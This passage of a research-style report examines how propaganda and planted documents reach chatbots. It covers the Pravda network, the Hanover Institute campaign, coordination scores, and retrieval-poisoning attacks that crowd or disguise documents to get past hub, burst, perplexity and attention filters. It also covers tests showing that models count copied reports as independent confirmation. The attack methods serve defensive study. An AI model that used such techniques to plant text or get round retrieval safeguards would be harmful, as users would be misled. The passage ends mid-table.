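| On well-known claims | 96 | 0 |

The number of Pravda citations also depended on the chatbot. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini never cited a Pravda site, Grok-2 did so six times, and Copilot accounted for the other 28. On the first two groups of questions, Copilot cited Pravda in 35% of its answers. Averages such as the 8% for all citations or the 33% in NewsGuard's report therefore depend largely on which questions and chatbots a study includes. Neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user comes across a Pravda claim.

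The two studies also scored answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as a failure only if it confirmed the false claim. They say NewsGuard also counted answers that mentioned a claim but flagged it as disinformation, and used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. NewsGuard did not publish its full list of prompts or its scoring rules, so outsiders can't recalculate its figure. The stricter rule also has a weakness. About ten of the answers that cited Pravda presented its stories as one side of "conflicting reports", which probably helps propagandists but did not count as a failure.

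The 416 answers provide less evidence than 416 independent tests would. Every chatbot except Gemini gave the same verdict in 96% to 97% of repeated sessions, so four sessions are little better than one. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 confirmations of false claims without ever citing Pravda, and only four answers from any chatbot used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the failures must have had another cause, such as different sites carrying the same stories, the training data or invention by the chatbot.

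Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would make Pravda citations appear across all kinds of question, but they found citations only where reliable coverage was scarce, in what are called data voids. This is good evidence that Pravda can't compete with established sources in live search. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, because a data void explains why a planted page had no competition but not why the page was there. The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids but consider it unlikely here, since Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) gives NewsGuard's view that propaganda exploits these voids, so the two sides disagree less about the mechanism than their headline figures suggest.

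Citations also reveal little about training data, because a model that absorbed a claim during training could repeat it without a link. The DFRLab audit suggests that models were unlikely to have absorbed Pravda claims through Common Crawl by April 2025, since the archive held only 37 English Pravda articles five months earlier. Both studies tested models that are now old, and the archive contains far more Pravda material today.

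### A score for coordination

Servers and registration records don't help link suspected publishers that are accounts on a shared platform, so researchers have to rely on what the accounts post and when. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, combined four measures of content and timing into a score. They applied it to 353,223 messages and comments about six international events, from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities.

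| Measure | How to calculate it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning, H | Convert each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then average the similarity of all pairs from one source | Raises it |
| Burstiness, B | Compare the standard deviation σ of the gaps between posts with their mean μ: (σ − μ) / (σ + μ) | Raises it |
| Shared phrases, R | Take each source's 100 most frequent three-word phrases, divide the number that two sources share by the number of different phrases in both lists, and average over all other sources | Raises it |
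| Variety of vocabulary, D | Find the share of different words in each stretch of 500 words, then average | Lowers it |

Burstiness is −1 for a source that posts exactly every ten minutes and about 0 for one that posts at random. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 56 minutes, the mean is 12 and the standard deviation 22, so B is 10/34, or 0.29. To combine the measures, the researchers rescale each one so that the lowest source in an event gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then calculate

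score = 0.25 × (H + B + R − D).

The score can therefore range from −0.25 to 0.75.

Similarity of meaning alone would have been a misleading sign of coordination. In most of the events, Rybar, a pro-Russian military analysis channel with more than 1.3 million subscribers, scored highest on this measure among the Telegram channels. A simpler explanation than coordination is that Rybar writes about little except Russian military operations. The Reddit community CredibleDefense scored even higher, at 0.51 to 0.62, because its members discuss one specialist subject in the same technical terms.

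On the combined score, Rybar came last among the Telegram channels in every event. Antonakaki and Ioannidis take this as proof that several measures work better than one, but Rybar's low rank is as misleading as its high one, because extra measures don't help if they are invalid for the source. Rybar writes in Russian, which has more word forms than English, so its vocabulary looks more varied. It also can't share three-word phrases with channels that write in English. The researchers recognise both problems and leave Rybar out of their vocabulary comparison, but still include the distorted figures in its combined score.

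The score's more basic weakness is that only one of its four measures, shared phrases, compares one source with another. The other three describe a single source, and a channel can be repetitive, narrow and erratic without coordinating with anyone. Even the phrases the channels shared most were largely subjects in the news, such as "president donald trump" and "rare earth minerals".

Timing did not prove a link either. All six Telegram channels posted in the same six-hour period 21.5% of the time during the Ukraine war, although they included supporters of both sides. The two channels most often active in the same hours were DDGeopolitics, an aggregator with a multipolar view of world affairs, and the pro-Ukrainian Kyiv Independent.

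IntelSlava, another pro-Russian channel, had the highest score in the Telegram ranking for the war, at 0.45. WarTranslated, a channel on the Ukrainian side that translates material from the front, scored almost as high, at 0.41. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had no list of sources known to be coordinated, so they can't report a detection rate or a false-positive rate. Investigators can use the score to choose which accounts to examine, but a high value needs confirmation from other evidence, such as shared administrators or leaked instructions.

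### Separate hosting and staggered posting

The Pravda network's operators seem not to have minded that the links between its sites were easy to see. By 2025 the network published many of its articles on subdomains of one address, which is stronger evidence of a link than a shared server. A more careful operator could give each site its own host, registration date and design, which takes little work for five sites but more for 500.

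Hiding a link after publication is less reliable than using separate hosting from the start, because outside records keep the old version. VIGINUM connected TigerWeb to the network even though the logo and Gmail address had disappeared. Known cases can't show how well separate hosting works, since a network that hid all its links wouldn't be among them. An attacker can also post in other people's comment sections instead of running websites, which leaves no hosting to compare.

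Staggered posting weakens the timing evidence. Rybar posted steadily, with a burstiness of only 0.05 to 0.10, which Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute to a production schedule. IntelSlava's burstiness reached 0.73, and Reddit's large news communities scored about as high because their members all react when a story breaks. A filter for bursts would therefore flag many honest news readers and miss a program that posts at even intervals. Spreading posts over weeks would make a campaign about breaking news less useful, but it would do little harm to one meant to reach next year's training data.

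### Institutes that look respectable

Some operations focus on one credible publisher instead of many crude ones. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as an expert community based in Israel. Its website contained copied academic work under the wrong names. OpenAI had noticed AI-generated social media posts promoting the institute, and it banned a group of ChatGPT accounts originating in Russia. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that the users had hidden their location with VPNs, services that route a connection through another country.

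OpenAI made the connection to Russia by investigating its own users, and outsiders can't check its account records. They can look up the copied papers, but finding the original of a misattributed paper shows that an institute is dishonest, not who runs it.

Other campaigns avoid that mistake by using real sources. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes nine websites built for Israel with the help of a firm linked to Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager. The team tested the content on a simulated AI platform and found that well-sourced material was among the most likely to be used. If that finding is correct, people who plant text have good reason to cite real documents and get the details right, and checks for errors will catch less of what they publish.

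### The Hanover Institute

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing on 6 August 2026. It looks like an American think tank and publishes unsigned reports on Israel, the Palestinians and antisemitism, most with a question as the title. Politico first reported that it was part of an Israeli government communications effort.

The strongest evidence comes from filings under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government to register. The Jerusalem Post independently examined the filings. Piro, a New York media company, registered to work for Havas Media Germany on behalf of LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. The filings include a 30 April order for $900,000 of digital storytelling and a 20 July order for a $100,000 "Fact-Based Content Initiative". Piro later filed Hanover's reports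 as material distributed under the same registration.

The filings don't establish that Piro received all of this money or that all of it was for Hanover, and they don't identify the institute's researchers or founder. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) states that Piro has received the $900,000, which goes further than the records the Post describes.

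On its website, Hanover describes itself as government-funded, names Piro and LaPam, and gives the registration number. It also states that every report goes to the US Department of Justice. A department list confirms regular filings from 7 August to 4 September, but the file numbers reach only 60, and Hanover had published more than 100 reports by mid-August. Some files may contain several reports.

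The text of a report reveals almost none of these links. The Hanover Institute's *Does Israel's Government Promote a Jewish Supremacist Agenda?* (2026) lists laws, votes and court rulings with their dates. It gives the conclusions of Human Rights Watch and the Israeli rights group B'Tselem, then the Israeli government's objections to such descriptions. It includes a section on its own limitations and reaches no verdict. It then turns to studies of antisemitic posts, but acknowledges that none of them measures people who apply the label to government policy.

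Responsible Statecraft found that many of the reports end by connecting their subject to rising antisemitism. It also found reports that contradict the Israeli government, including one that calls foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents. Any slant lies mainly in which questions the institute asks and which facts it puts together, so a fact-checker could find every statement in a report correct and still miss the slant.

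GPTZero labelled 11 of 12 Hanover reports as AI-written with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence. For *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, 404 Media had Pangram check three reports, and it classed everything except the bibliographies as machine-written. Using AI may explain how Hanover could publish more than 30 reports in a day, but these results don't show who paid for them.

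The institute probably wrote for chatbots, though this is not proven. Piro advertises a service called "AI Story Optimization" and offers content designed for how language models assess credibility. Hanover's site also has a file that makes its pages easier for language models to read, though ordinary companies use such files too. But Piro's agreement doesn't mention influencing AI, and Piro co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that the work puts accurate, sourced facts into the public record.

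There is little evidence that Hanover's reports changed chatbots' conclusions. Politico found that ChatGPT cited Hanover in answer to neutral questions. The Jerusalem Post asked several chatbots whether Israel's army was the most moral in the world, and Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover. Claude and Gemini did not cite it, and Grok gave no sources. The question was almost identical to the title of a Hanover report, which made a citation more likely, just as the obscure questions did for Pravda. Neither outlet compared the answers with those the chatbots gave before August, so the tests show only that some chatbots used Hanover's reports.

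Hanover's disclosure is at the foot of each web page. A search system that cuts pages into passages can easily separate a paragraph about a court ruling from the notice of who paid for it. A user who sees only the chatbot's answer may then never learn that the Israeli government funded the source.

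## Groups of documents that crowd one question

Document stores often lose evidence about a page's server and owner because they may keep little more than its text. But a store can still calculate how closely each document matches any question. A defender can therefore look for an unusual group of documents that closely match one question, even if each document looks ordinary on its own.

### How a store finds the nearest documents

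An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers. BGE-large, a widely used open model, produces 1,024 numbers per text. Texts about the same thing get similar vectors, even if they use different words. The model also turns a user's question into a vector, and the store fetches the documents whose vectors are closest to it.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If all vectors have length 1, the similarity of a question q and a document d is

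similarity = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ.

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, with only two numbers per vector, a question at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 to a document at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.80 to one at (1, 0), so the first document ranks higher.

Most systems fetch five or ten documents per question. If an attacker plants only one of ten, the model can compare it with nine honest documents. Neither that comparison nor a majority vote among the documents helps if the attacker fills all ten places. Doing so takes about ten documents however large the store is, because the planted documents compete only with the honest documents nearest to that question.

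### Documents that match too many questions

An attacker can also try to influence many questions with one document. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a few points tend to be close neighbours of many others, and a document at such a point is called a hub. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) presented a filter that rejects hubs before anyone can retrieve them.

The filter uses about 5,570 reference questions, most of them real, and records how similar each one is to its tenth-nearest document. A new document must beat that similarity to enter the question's top ten. The filter then calculates

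hub score = reference questions whose top ten the document would enter / all reference questions.

Pathak and Sharma set the threshold at 0.0007, or about four questions, so that the filter flagged 1% of ordinary documents. At the main attack setting, the filter caught every planted hub, including those that covered only one topic. When they turned topic hubs into text, the filter caught 91% on average over five runs and 79% in the worst run.

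The false alarms fall mostly on useful documents. In a collection of 100,000, the filter flagged 86% of the 1,000 honest documents that questions retrieved most often. It flagged 1.2% of randomly chosen documents, which suggests about 1,200 false alarms in the whole collection, and roughly 70% of those would be among these 1,000. Pathak and Sharma recommend checking where these frequently retrieved documents came from. They did not test attacks on a single question or attacks that use several documents together.

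### Ten ordinary-looking documents

Two months later, Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, tested that combination and defeated their own filter. A document written for one question ranks in the top ten for few questions, so its hub score is low, like that of most legitimate documents. Ten such documents filled an average of 9.96 of the target question's top ten places, and the filter admitted the whole group 99% of the time. The planted documents had a similarity of about 0.98 to the target question, although about 0.68 was enough to enter its top ten.

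The researchers tested whether this changed the answers by writing documents in ordinary prose that gave a made-up code as the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, repeated the code for 88% of the target questions, and never did so without the planted documents. A perplexity filter flagged none of them. Their median perplexity was 33, compared with 41 for honest text.

A stronger model might notice that a code is a strange answer to an ordinary question, but a real attacker would choose a more plausible claim.

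### Looking for bursts

Because the ten documents resemble one another, a defender can look for them by comparing documents that arrive together. Pathak and Sharma's second filter measures how similar each new document is to its closest matches in the same upload. Legitimate uploads can also contain similar documents, as when a company adds all the manuals for one product, so Pathak and Sharma set the threshold to flag 1% of real uploads on a single topic. The filter caught every group of near-identical planted documents.

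More varied documents got past it. They could differ from one another as much as the documents in an honest upload do and still have a similarity of about 0.92 to the question. Pathak and Sharma then added a check for documents that the same reference questions would retrieve. With every filter on, the most successful groups still took an average of 4.5 of the ten places, and 7.8 in a collection of general web text. Stricter thresholds that flagged up to 10% of honest uploads didn't lower the 4.5 average.

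The number of places the attacker gets depends heavily on the set-up. When the researchers rebuilt the test to compare five embedding models, the attacker got 8.8 places with BGE-large instead of 4.5, and between 7.6 and 9.3 across the five models.

The paper doesn't show that one set of documents can be fluent, pass all the filters and change the answer. The varied groups existed only as vectors. When Pathak and Sharma generated text token by token to match vectors, they got gibberish with a median perplexity of about 32,000, and a perplexity filter caught all of it. The fluent documents behind the 88% figure had to pass only the first filter. A language model could probably write ten documents that are both fluent and varied enough, but they didn't test this.

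*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in TrustRAG, a defence that removes tight clusters of retrieved documents, along with documents that conflict with the model's own knowledge. Mixing in harmless text and spreading the planted documents apart raised an attack's success rate from 8.7% to 29.1%, mostly because of the spreading. These changes made the documents less fluent, with an average perplexity of about 400 under GPT-2, so a perplexity filter might catch them.

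TrustRAG also removes legitimate documents. Jung and colleagues measured this effect without an attack, on the older HotpotQA questions and on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events that a model can't answer from memory.

| Questions | Retrieved documents removed | Correct without TrustRAG | Correct with TrustRAG | Correct with no documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoQA | 91.5% | 29.1% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
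| HotpotQA | 12.8% | 49.1% | 43.7% | 37.2% |

On NeoQA, the model did little better with TrustRAG than with no documents. The damage on HotpotQA was smaller, partly because TrustRAG removed less and partly because the model already knew many of the answers. Tests on questions the model can already answer can therefore understate the harm a filter does.

Searches can also return planted text because some stores make new documents searchable before a filter has finished checking them. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that hides any document still unchecked after one second. When the checking program was overloaded, the rule cut the median number of times that searches returned planted text from 34 to 7. It also hid all six legitimate documents in each test, typically for about five seconds. Checking every document before publishing it reduced the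 number to zero and delayed legitimate documents by 6.3 seconds, which would be a problem for few document stores.

Neither policy helps if the check is wrong. Xu and colleagues built a check that looks for repetition within a document and for distance from existing documents. It refused 125 of 128 planted documents of the kind they had tuned it for, but only 4 of 64 (6%) of another kind. It also refused 65 of 320 honest documents (20%), so a refusal was evidence against the second kind of planting.

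### Could any check at entry work?

Pathak and Sharma argue that a better filter wouldn't solve the problem. A planted group is a set of similar documents on a subject that the reference questions barely cover. An honest specialist upload, such as a museum's notes on one type of clock, fits the same description. The two differ in whether users want the documents, which a filter can't tell when they arrive because nobody has asked about them yet.

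Their proof reuses the bound for authorship detectors, with D now the total variation distance between planted groups and honest uploads. The bound covers any test that uses only the vectors of the new documents and the reference questions. If D is close to zero, every such test must flag honest uploads almost as often as it catches planted groups. The bound doesn't show that D is close to zero, so the conclusion depends on an experiment.

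Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of planted and honest groups, using a wide range of measures available at entry, including how similar the documents were to each other and how close they were to the reference questions. When the honest uploads occupied the same kind of position as the planted groups, its AUROC was 0.46, no better than guessing. With its false-positive rate set to 1% on a mixture of honest uploads, the classifier caught 4.2% of planted groups and flagged 3.8% of the honest uploads in matching positions. Compared with those uploads, a flag raises the odds that a group was planted by a factor of only 1.1.

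But the researchers had made the matching uploads artificially, by moving the vectors of real documents to positions that the first filter would admit. When they left the vectors in place, the classifier separated real documents from planted groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00), even on specialist topics that the reference questions barely covered. The argument therefore depends on how often honest uploads arrive in the positions that the attack uses. Some surely do, but the paper has no data on how many. If they are rare, a filter could quarantine everything in those positions without losing many honest documents. Also, the fact that one classifier failed doesn't prove that every other classifier would.

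The limit doesn't apply to checks on the documents' wording or on records of who uploaded them, such as a hash list. Jung and colleagues tested a simple wording check that removed retrieved documents containing the user's question almost verbatim. It held three earlier attacks below 12% success, but their own attack, which doesn't repeat the question, succeeded between 26% and 78% of the time, depending on the questions and the model.

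### Watching which questions users ask

Once people start querying the store, a detector can use their questions, which weren't available when the documents were added. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that checks how many of the documents retrieved for a question are new, and how many different questions retrieve the same new group. They expect genuine documents on a new subject to be retrieved for many questions, and a planted group to be retrieved only for the question it targets.

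The test of the detector used 300 attacked questions, with 300 honest new uploads in the same store. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught every attack, while the classifier at entry caught 4.2%. The detector also correctly ignored 714 ordinary questions that retrieved the honest uploads.

The margin between honest and planted groups may be small. With 714 questions for 300 uploads, the average honest upload drew about 2.4 questions, compared with one for a planted group. An honest upload that only one person asks about would look much like an attack. Comparing 4.2% with 100% may also be partly unfair, because the paper doesn't state whether these 300 uploads were in the difficult positions where the classifier failed.

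Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that the signal weakens when a question has real demand. An attacker could target popular subjects, spread documents over several questions, wait until the documents no longer count as new, or ask questions to imitate demand. Pathak and Sharma tested none of these tactics, so the 100% result applies only to an attacker who doesn't adapt. Scammers also have the most to gain from popular subjects. Many travellers ask for the same airline's phone number in slightly different words, and a fake support page could match most of those questions.

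A detector that runs only once there is demand for a question also can't protect the first people who ask it. If attacks are rare, most of its flags will be false alarms, even at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Reading the model while it answers

Some detectors use the language model's activations, which are the numbers each of its layers produces as it processes the question and the retrieved documents. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) trained a small neural network to recognise activations that precede an answer changed by planted text. The network caught about 98% of these answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7% of correct ones, depending on the model and the questions. It worked even when all five retrieved documents were planted.

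These results came from models that are now old. The test compared successful attacks only with correct answers, not with mistakes made without an attack, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise wrong answers rather than planted text. The test also didn't include an attacker who knew about the detector.

RevPRAG did much worse in a later test. *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.75 for it on three sets of questions that require several facts. Some of the decline may be because the test also counted attacks that failed to change the answer, which RevPRAG was not designed to detect.

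Ren and colleagues' own detector, D-SCAN, uses attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word when it writes the next one. Attention tends to concentrate on planted documents. D-SCAN reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.93 when it examined ten answers to each question, and 0.80 to 0.88 with one. Every set of five documents contained two planted ones, and this test didn't include an adaptive attacker either.

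In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) tested their filter, which removes retrieved documents that receive unusually high attention, against adaptive attackers. Given one clean and one poisoned set of documents for the same question, the filter's underlying measure identified the poisoned set 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Users of commercial models normally can't see attention weights, but the researchers got similar protection for GPT-4o by using the weights from a small open model.

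Attackers who optimised their text against the filter succeeded up to 35% of the time. They needed full access to the model and about 1,000 times the usual computing time, which meant up to three hours for one question. Choudhary and colleagues concluded that such attacks were impractical at scale.

A little over a year later, *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) described a much less demanding attack, which needed no access to the model's internals and at most 25 trial queries per target question. The attack divided a false claim between two documents, neither of which stated it outright, so that the model would infer it. With two planted documents among ten, it succeeded on 72.3% of Natural Questions despite the attention filter, compared with at most 16.7% for earlier attacks.

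Crowding could defeat the attention filter even without such a disguise. The filter relies on most of the retrieved documents being honest, so that the attention on a planted one stands out. If all ten are planted, the model may spread its attention over them as evenly as it would over ten honest documents.

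## Telling copies from independent reports

Ten documents that make the same claim are much weaker evidence for it if nine of them repeat the tenth. Journalists have a rule that ten newspapers reprinting one news agency's story count as one source. The BBC's *Breaking News*, a guide for its news website staff, sets a general aim of two independent sources before a story runs, with exceptions. For example, the Associated Press alone is enough for what the Pentagon has announced, but a death toll from the Press Association, a British agency, needs checking first.

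An AI system that retrieves ten passages for a question needs a similar rule, because an attacker can publish one false story in ten places with little more effort than publishing it once. To apply the rule, the system has to find out which reports are copies.

### What independence means

Similar wording, shared information, separate reporting and truth are easy to confuse. Two reporters who read the same thermometer may write nearly identical sentences without copying. A rewritten agency story may take all its information from the original without sharing a long phrase with it. Reporters who work separately can all misread the same court ruling, and a report that no other report supports can be right.

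Software can estimate whether one report derives from another by comparing their wording. The comparison doesn't show how a reporter gathered the information, and independent reporting doesn't guarantee that a claim is true.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that the text of the reports isn't always enough to tell copying from independent agreement. (In computer security, a Sybil attack is one person posing as many.) Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and any one report is right 70% of the time. A single report of "yes" makes that answer 70% likely. If a second report of "yes" is a copy, the probability stays at 70%. If it is independent, it multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 again, raising the probability to 84.5%. The two reports may read the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the text can give the right probability in both. The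 best compromise, about 77%, is off by 7 percentage points either way. With ten reports of "yes", the probability is 70% if nine are copies of the first and over 99.9% if all are independent.

Reports that share a source can still add a little information, since one reader may notice what another missed. For m reports whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, Bara gives the number of independent reports they are worth as

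m / (1 + ρ(m − 1)).

If the errors in any two of m reports have correlation ρ, the reports count as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is m when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. Bara had a small language model repeatedly estimate a fictional company's revenue from a short memo. The model tended to repeat its mistakes, and the experiment's figures imply a ρ of about 0.81. Ten estimates from one memo therefore counted as only about 1.2 independent ones.

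Bara also tested a program that estimates the number of sources by grouping reports with similar explanations. Rewording the explanations changed its average estimate by 1.4 sources, but raising the true number of memos from one to four changed it by only 0.04. The test was deliberately harsh because the explanations came from fixed templates that contained nothing from the memos. This gave the program almost no chance of finding the true origin, whereas real copies usually retain some traces of the original.

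### Near-copies in 200,000 news articles

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched for such traces in 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Their detector slides a five-word window along each article and records every sequence, called a shingle. "The council approved the new bridge on Monday" has eight words and therefore four shingles, from "the council approved the new" to "the new bridge on Monday". The similarity of two articles is

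similarity = shingles that appear in both / different shingles that appear in either.

A 100-word article has 96 shingles. If an editor replaces one word in the middle, five shingles change and the similarity is 91/101, or 0.90. If the editor instead cuts the last 30 words, 66 of the 96 shingles remain and the similarity is 0.69. The detector links articles from different outlets if their similarity is about 0.6 or higher.

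Comparing every pair of 200,000 articles would take 20 billion comparisons, so the detector uses a shortcut called MinHash. A scrambling formula turns each shingle into a number, and the detector keeps only the smallest number for each article. The chance that two articles have the same smallest number equals their similarity. The detector does this with 64 different formulas and estimates the similarity of two articles as the share of their 64 numbers that match. It then compares only articles that match on some of these numbers.

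The detector linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9% of the sample, to a near-copy at another outlet. These articles formed 12,243 groups of linked copies, called copy chains. Most chains covered two outlets, but 165 covered more than ten. The true share of articles with a near-copy is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and left out many of the matching articles.

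Outlets usually copy text for ordinary business reasons. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 carried the same agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were licensed content, 8 reproduced a press release and 1 was an article republished from another outlet. The other 27 pairs were errors, all caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages. Removing repeated lines before the comparison raised the share of correct links from 82% to 97%. An AI assistant drafted the labels for the sample. Two authors then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, and agreed with each other every time on whether a pair was truly connected.

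Metales and colleagues also tested the detector on copies they made themselves. It linked 92% of reprints they had edited as a newspaper might, by removing the agency credit and cutting the end. It linked none of the 200 articles that phi4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, had paraphrased, and none of the paraphrases by two other models.

Removing duplicates from the training data for one small language model cut the collected tokens by 11.6%, according to *MobileLLM-R2* (2026). But deduplication that relies on matching text will miss reworded copies, as hashes did in the *TriShieldRAG* tests.

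### How language models react to copies

Metales and colleagues tested whether language models mistake copies for independent confirmation. They showed four models short news reports and asked whether a claim was true. In the main test, the claims were 80 lies about invented people, such as a false birthplace, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Most of the outlets were also invented. The table shows the share of lies that each model accepted.

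| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three copies, with a table listing their source | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

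Showing three copies of a report instead of one raised acceptance of lies from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2, a small Meta model, and from 21% to 90% for phi4. Forcing a yes-or-no answer doesn't explain the effect, because when phi4 could also answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the lies after one report and 4% after three copies. Three copies from a single outlet did not persuade Llama 3.2 at all, so it reacted to the number of outlets rather than the number of reports.

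More copies didn't always make a model more likely to accept the lie. With ten copies, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4. Metales and colleagues couldn't fully explain the drop, but they showed that prompt length didn't cause it in phi4.

The note about the shared source made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. It had some effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that model's main weakness was accepting a single report nearly every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note completely and accepted none of the lies.

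A model that counted sources correctly would have treated the three copies as one report and accepted about 64% of the claims, the same share as after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently took the note as a warning instead, and it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. A mistaken note could therefore lead a model to reject genuine news. All four models accepted true and false claims about these people at nearly the same rates, so their acceptance was no evidence that a claim was true.

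### Newer models

These four models are now old, and the best newer ones handle dependent reports much better when the dependence is explained to them. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources. The prompt included how reliable each report was and how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another, so the correct probability could be calculated exactly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, counted three identical copies as about 2.9 separate reports.

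An instruction to count each source only once helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but it did harm when the reports shared a source label and had independent errors. Opus and Sol then followed the instruction exactly, ignored four useful reports out of six, and had a typical error of about 21 percentage points instead of almost none.

Real documents seldom come with such an explanation, and a model that can work out the connection may still not use it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical papers, because one clinical trial often produces several. In one case, GPT-5.5 correctly picked out the paper that came from a different trial of a migraine drug in all ten attempts. But when it weighed the evidence in separate sessions, it marked a second paper from the original trial as independent support five times out of five.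 The same thing happened with asthma and kidney disease. In each of two further cases, telling the model to group papers by trial reduced the error from four in five to none in five. These are very few cases, and repeating a question mainly shows that the model's answer is stable.

How much a model uses information about whether reports share a source can also depend on what else is in the prompt. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), two speakers made the same claim, based either on one shared record or on two separate ones. Having separate records changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 percentage points, but by less than one point in a test that also varied the speakers' past accuracy and the quality of the evidence.

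Research on plain repetition is mixed. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repeating a claim from a social media account could make it outweigh a conflicting claim from a government source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models give exact repeats less weight than their response to single messages would predict. Neither result offers much protection against reworded copies.

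### Why counting chains fails

A system could apply the journalist's rule without asking a model to judge anything, by grouping copies into chains and accepting a claim once it appears in two separate chains. Metales and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a language model that keeps learning from a month of news. Each copied lie arrived as one original and ten verbatim copies, and the detector recognised each copy 92% of the time.

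A detection rate of 92% is too low for this rule, because every copy the detector misses looks like a new source. If the misses are independent, the detector has a 0.92¹⁰, or 43%, chance of catching all ten copies. The chance that at least one passes as a second source is therefore 57%, which matches the share of copied lies that the rule accepted in the simulation. An attacker who sent 20 copies would raise that chance to 81%. To keep the chance below 5% with ten copies, the detector would have to recognise about 99.5% of copies.

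The rule also rejected half of the true claims, because the simulation assumed that half of all true news comes from a single source. A rule that counted reports instead of chains, and required three, did even worse, accepting every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims.

### One report per chain

Metales and colleagues got better results by keeping a language model as the judge and showing it only the earliest report from each chain. A missed copy still reaches the judge as a second report, but it no longer guarantees acceptance. The table compares this with showing the judge all the reports, up to ten.

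| Judge | Copied lies accepted, all reports | Copied lies accepted, one per chain | True claims accepted, all reports | True claims accepted, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

The method lowered the acceptance rate for lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and for true claims by at most about 4. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least, because removing copies makes no difference when a judge accepts a lie after the first report. Error rates remained high for every judge. Even with one report per chain, phi4 accepted a third of the copied lies and rejected half of the truths.

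Removing copies also depends on grouping reports correctly. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words of argument, divided in different ways. Presenting one source as four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Wrongly merging honest reports can therefore do about as much damage per mistake as missing copies.

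### Looking for new names and figures

Matching five-word sequences does nothing against reworded copies, so Metales and colleagues looked for something that survives rewording. A model that rewrites an article usually keeps its names, dates and numbers. A reporter who covers the same event separately tends to add some, such as another witness or a different estimate of the damage. When a later report resembles an earlier one in topic, the test calculates

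novelty = names and figures in the later report that are absent from the earlier one / all names and figures in the later report.

It also counts quotations, but these added nothing. The test flags the later report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4.

Suppose a rewritten story about a factory fire contains ten names and figures. Two of them don't appear in the original, perhaps because the rewriter changed "24" to "two dozen" and the program requires an exact match. The novelty is 2/10, or 0.20, and the test flags the story as a copy. If the rewriter also invents four details, six of 14 items are new, so the novelty rises to 0.43 and the story passes as independent.

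The table shows how often the test flagged different kinds of report.

| Later report | Flagged as a copy |
|---|---|
| Rewritten by phi4 | 91% |
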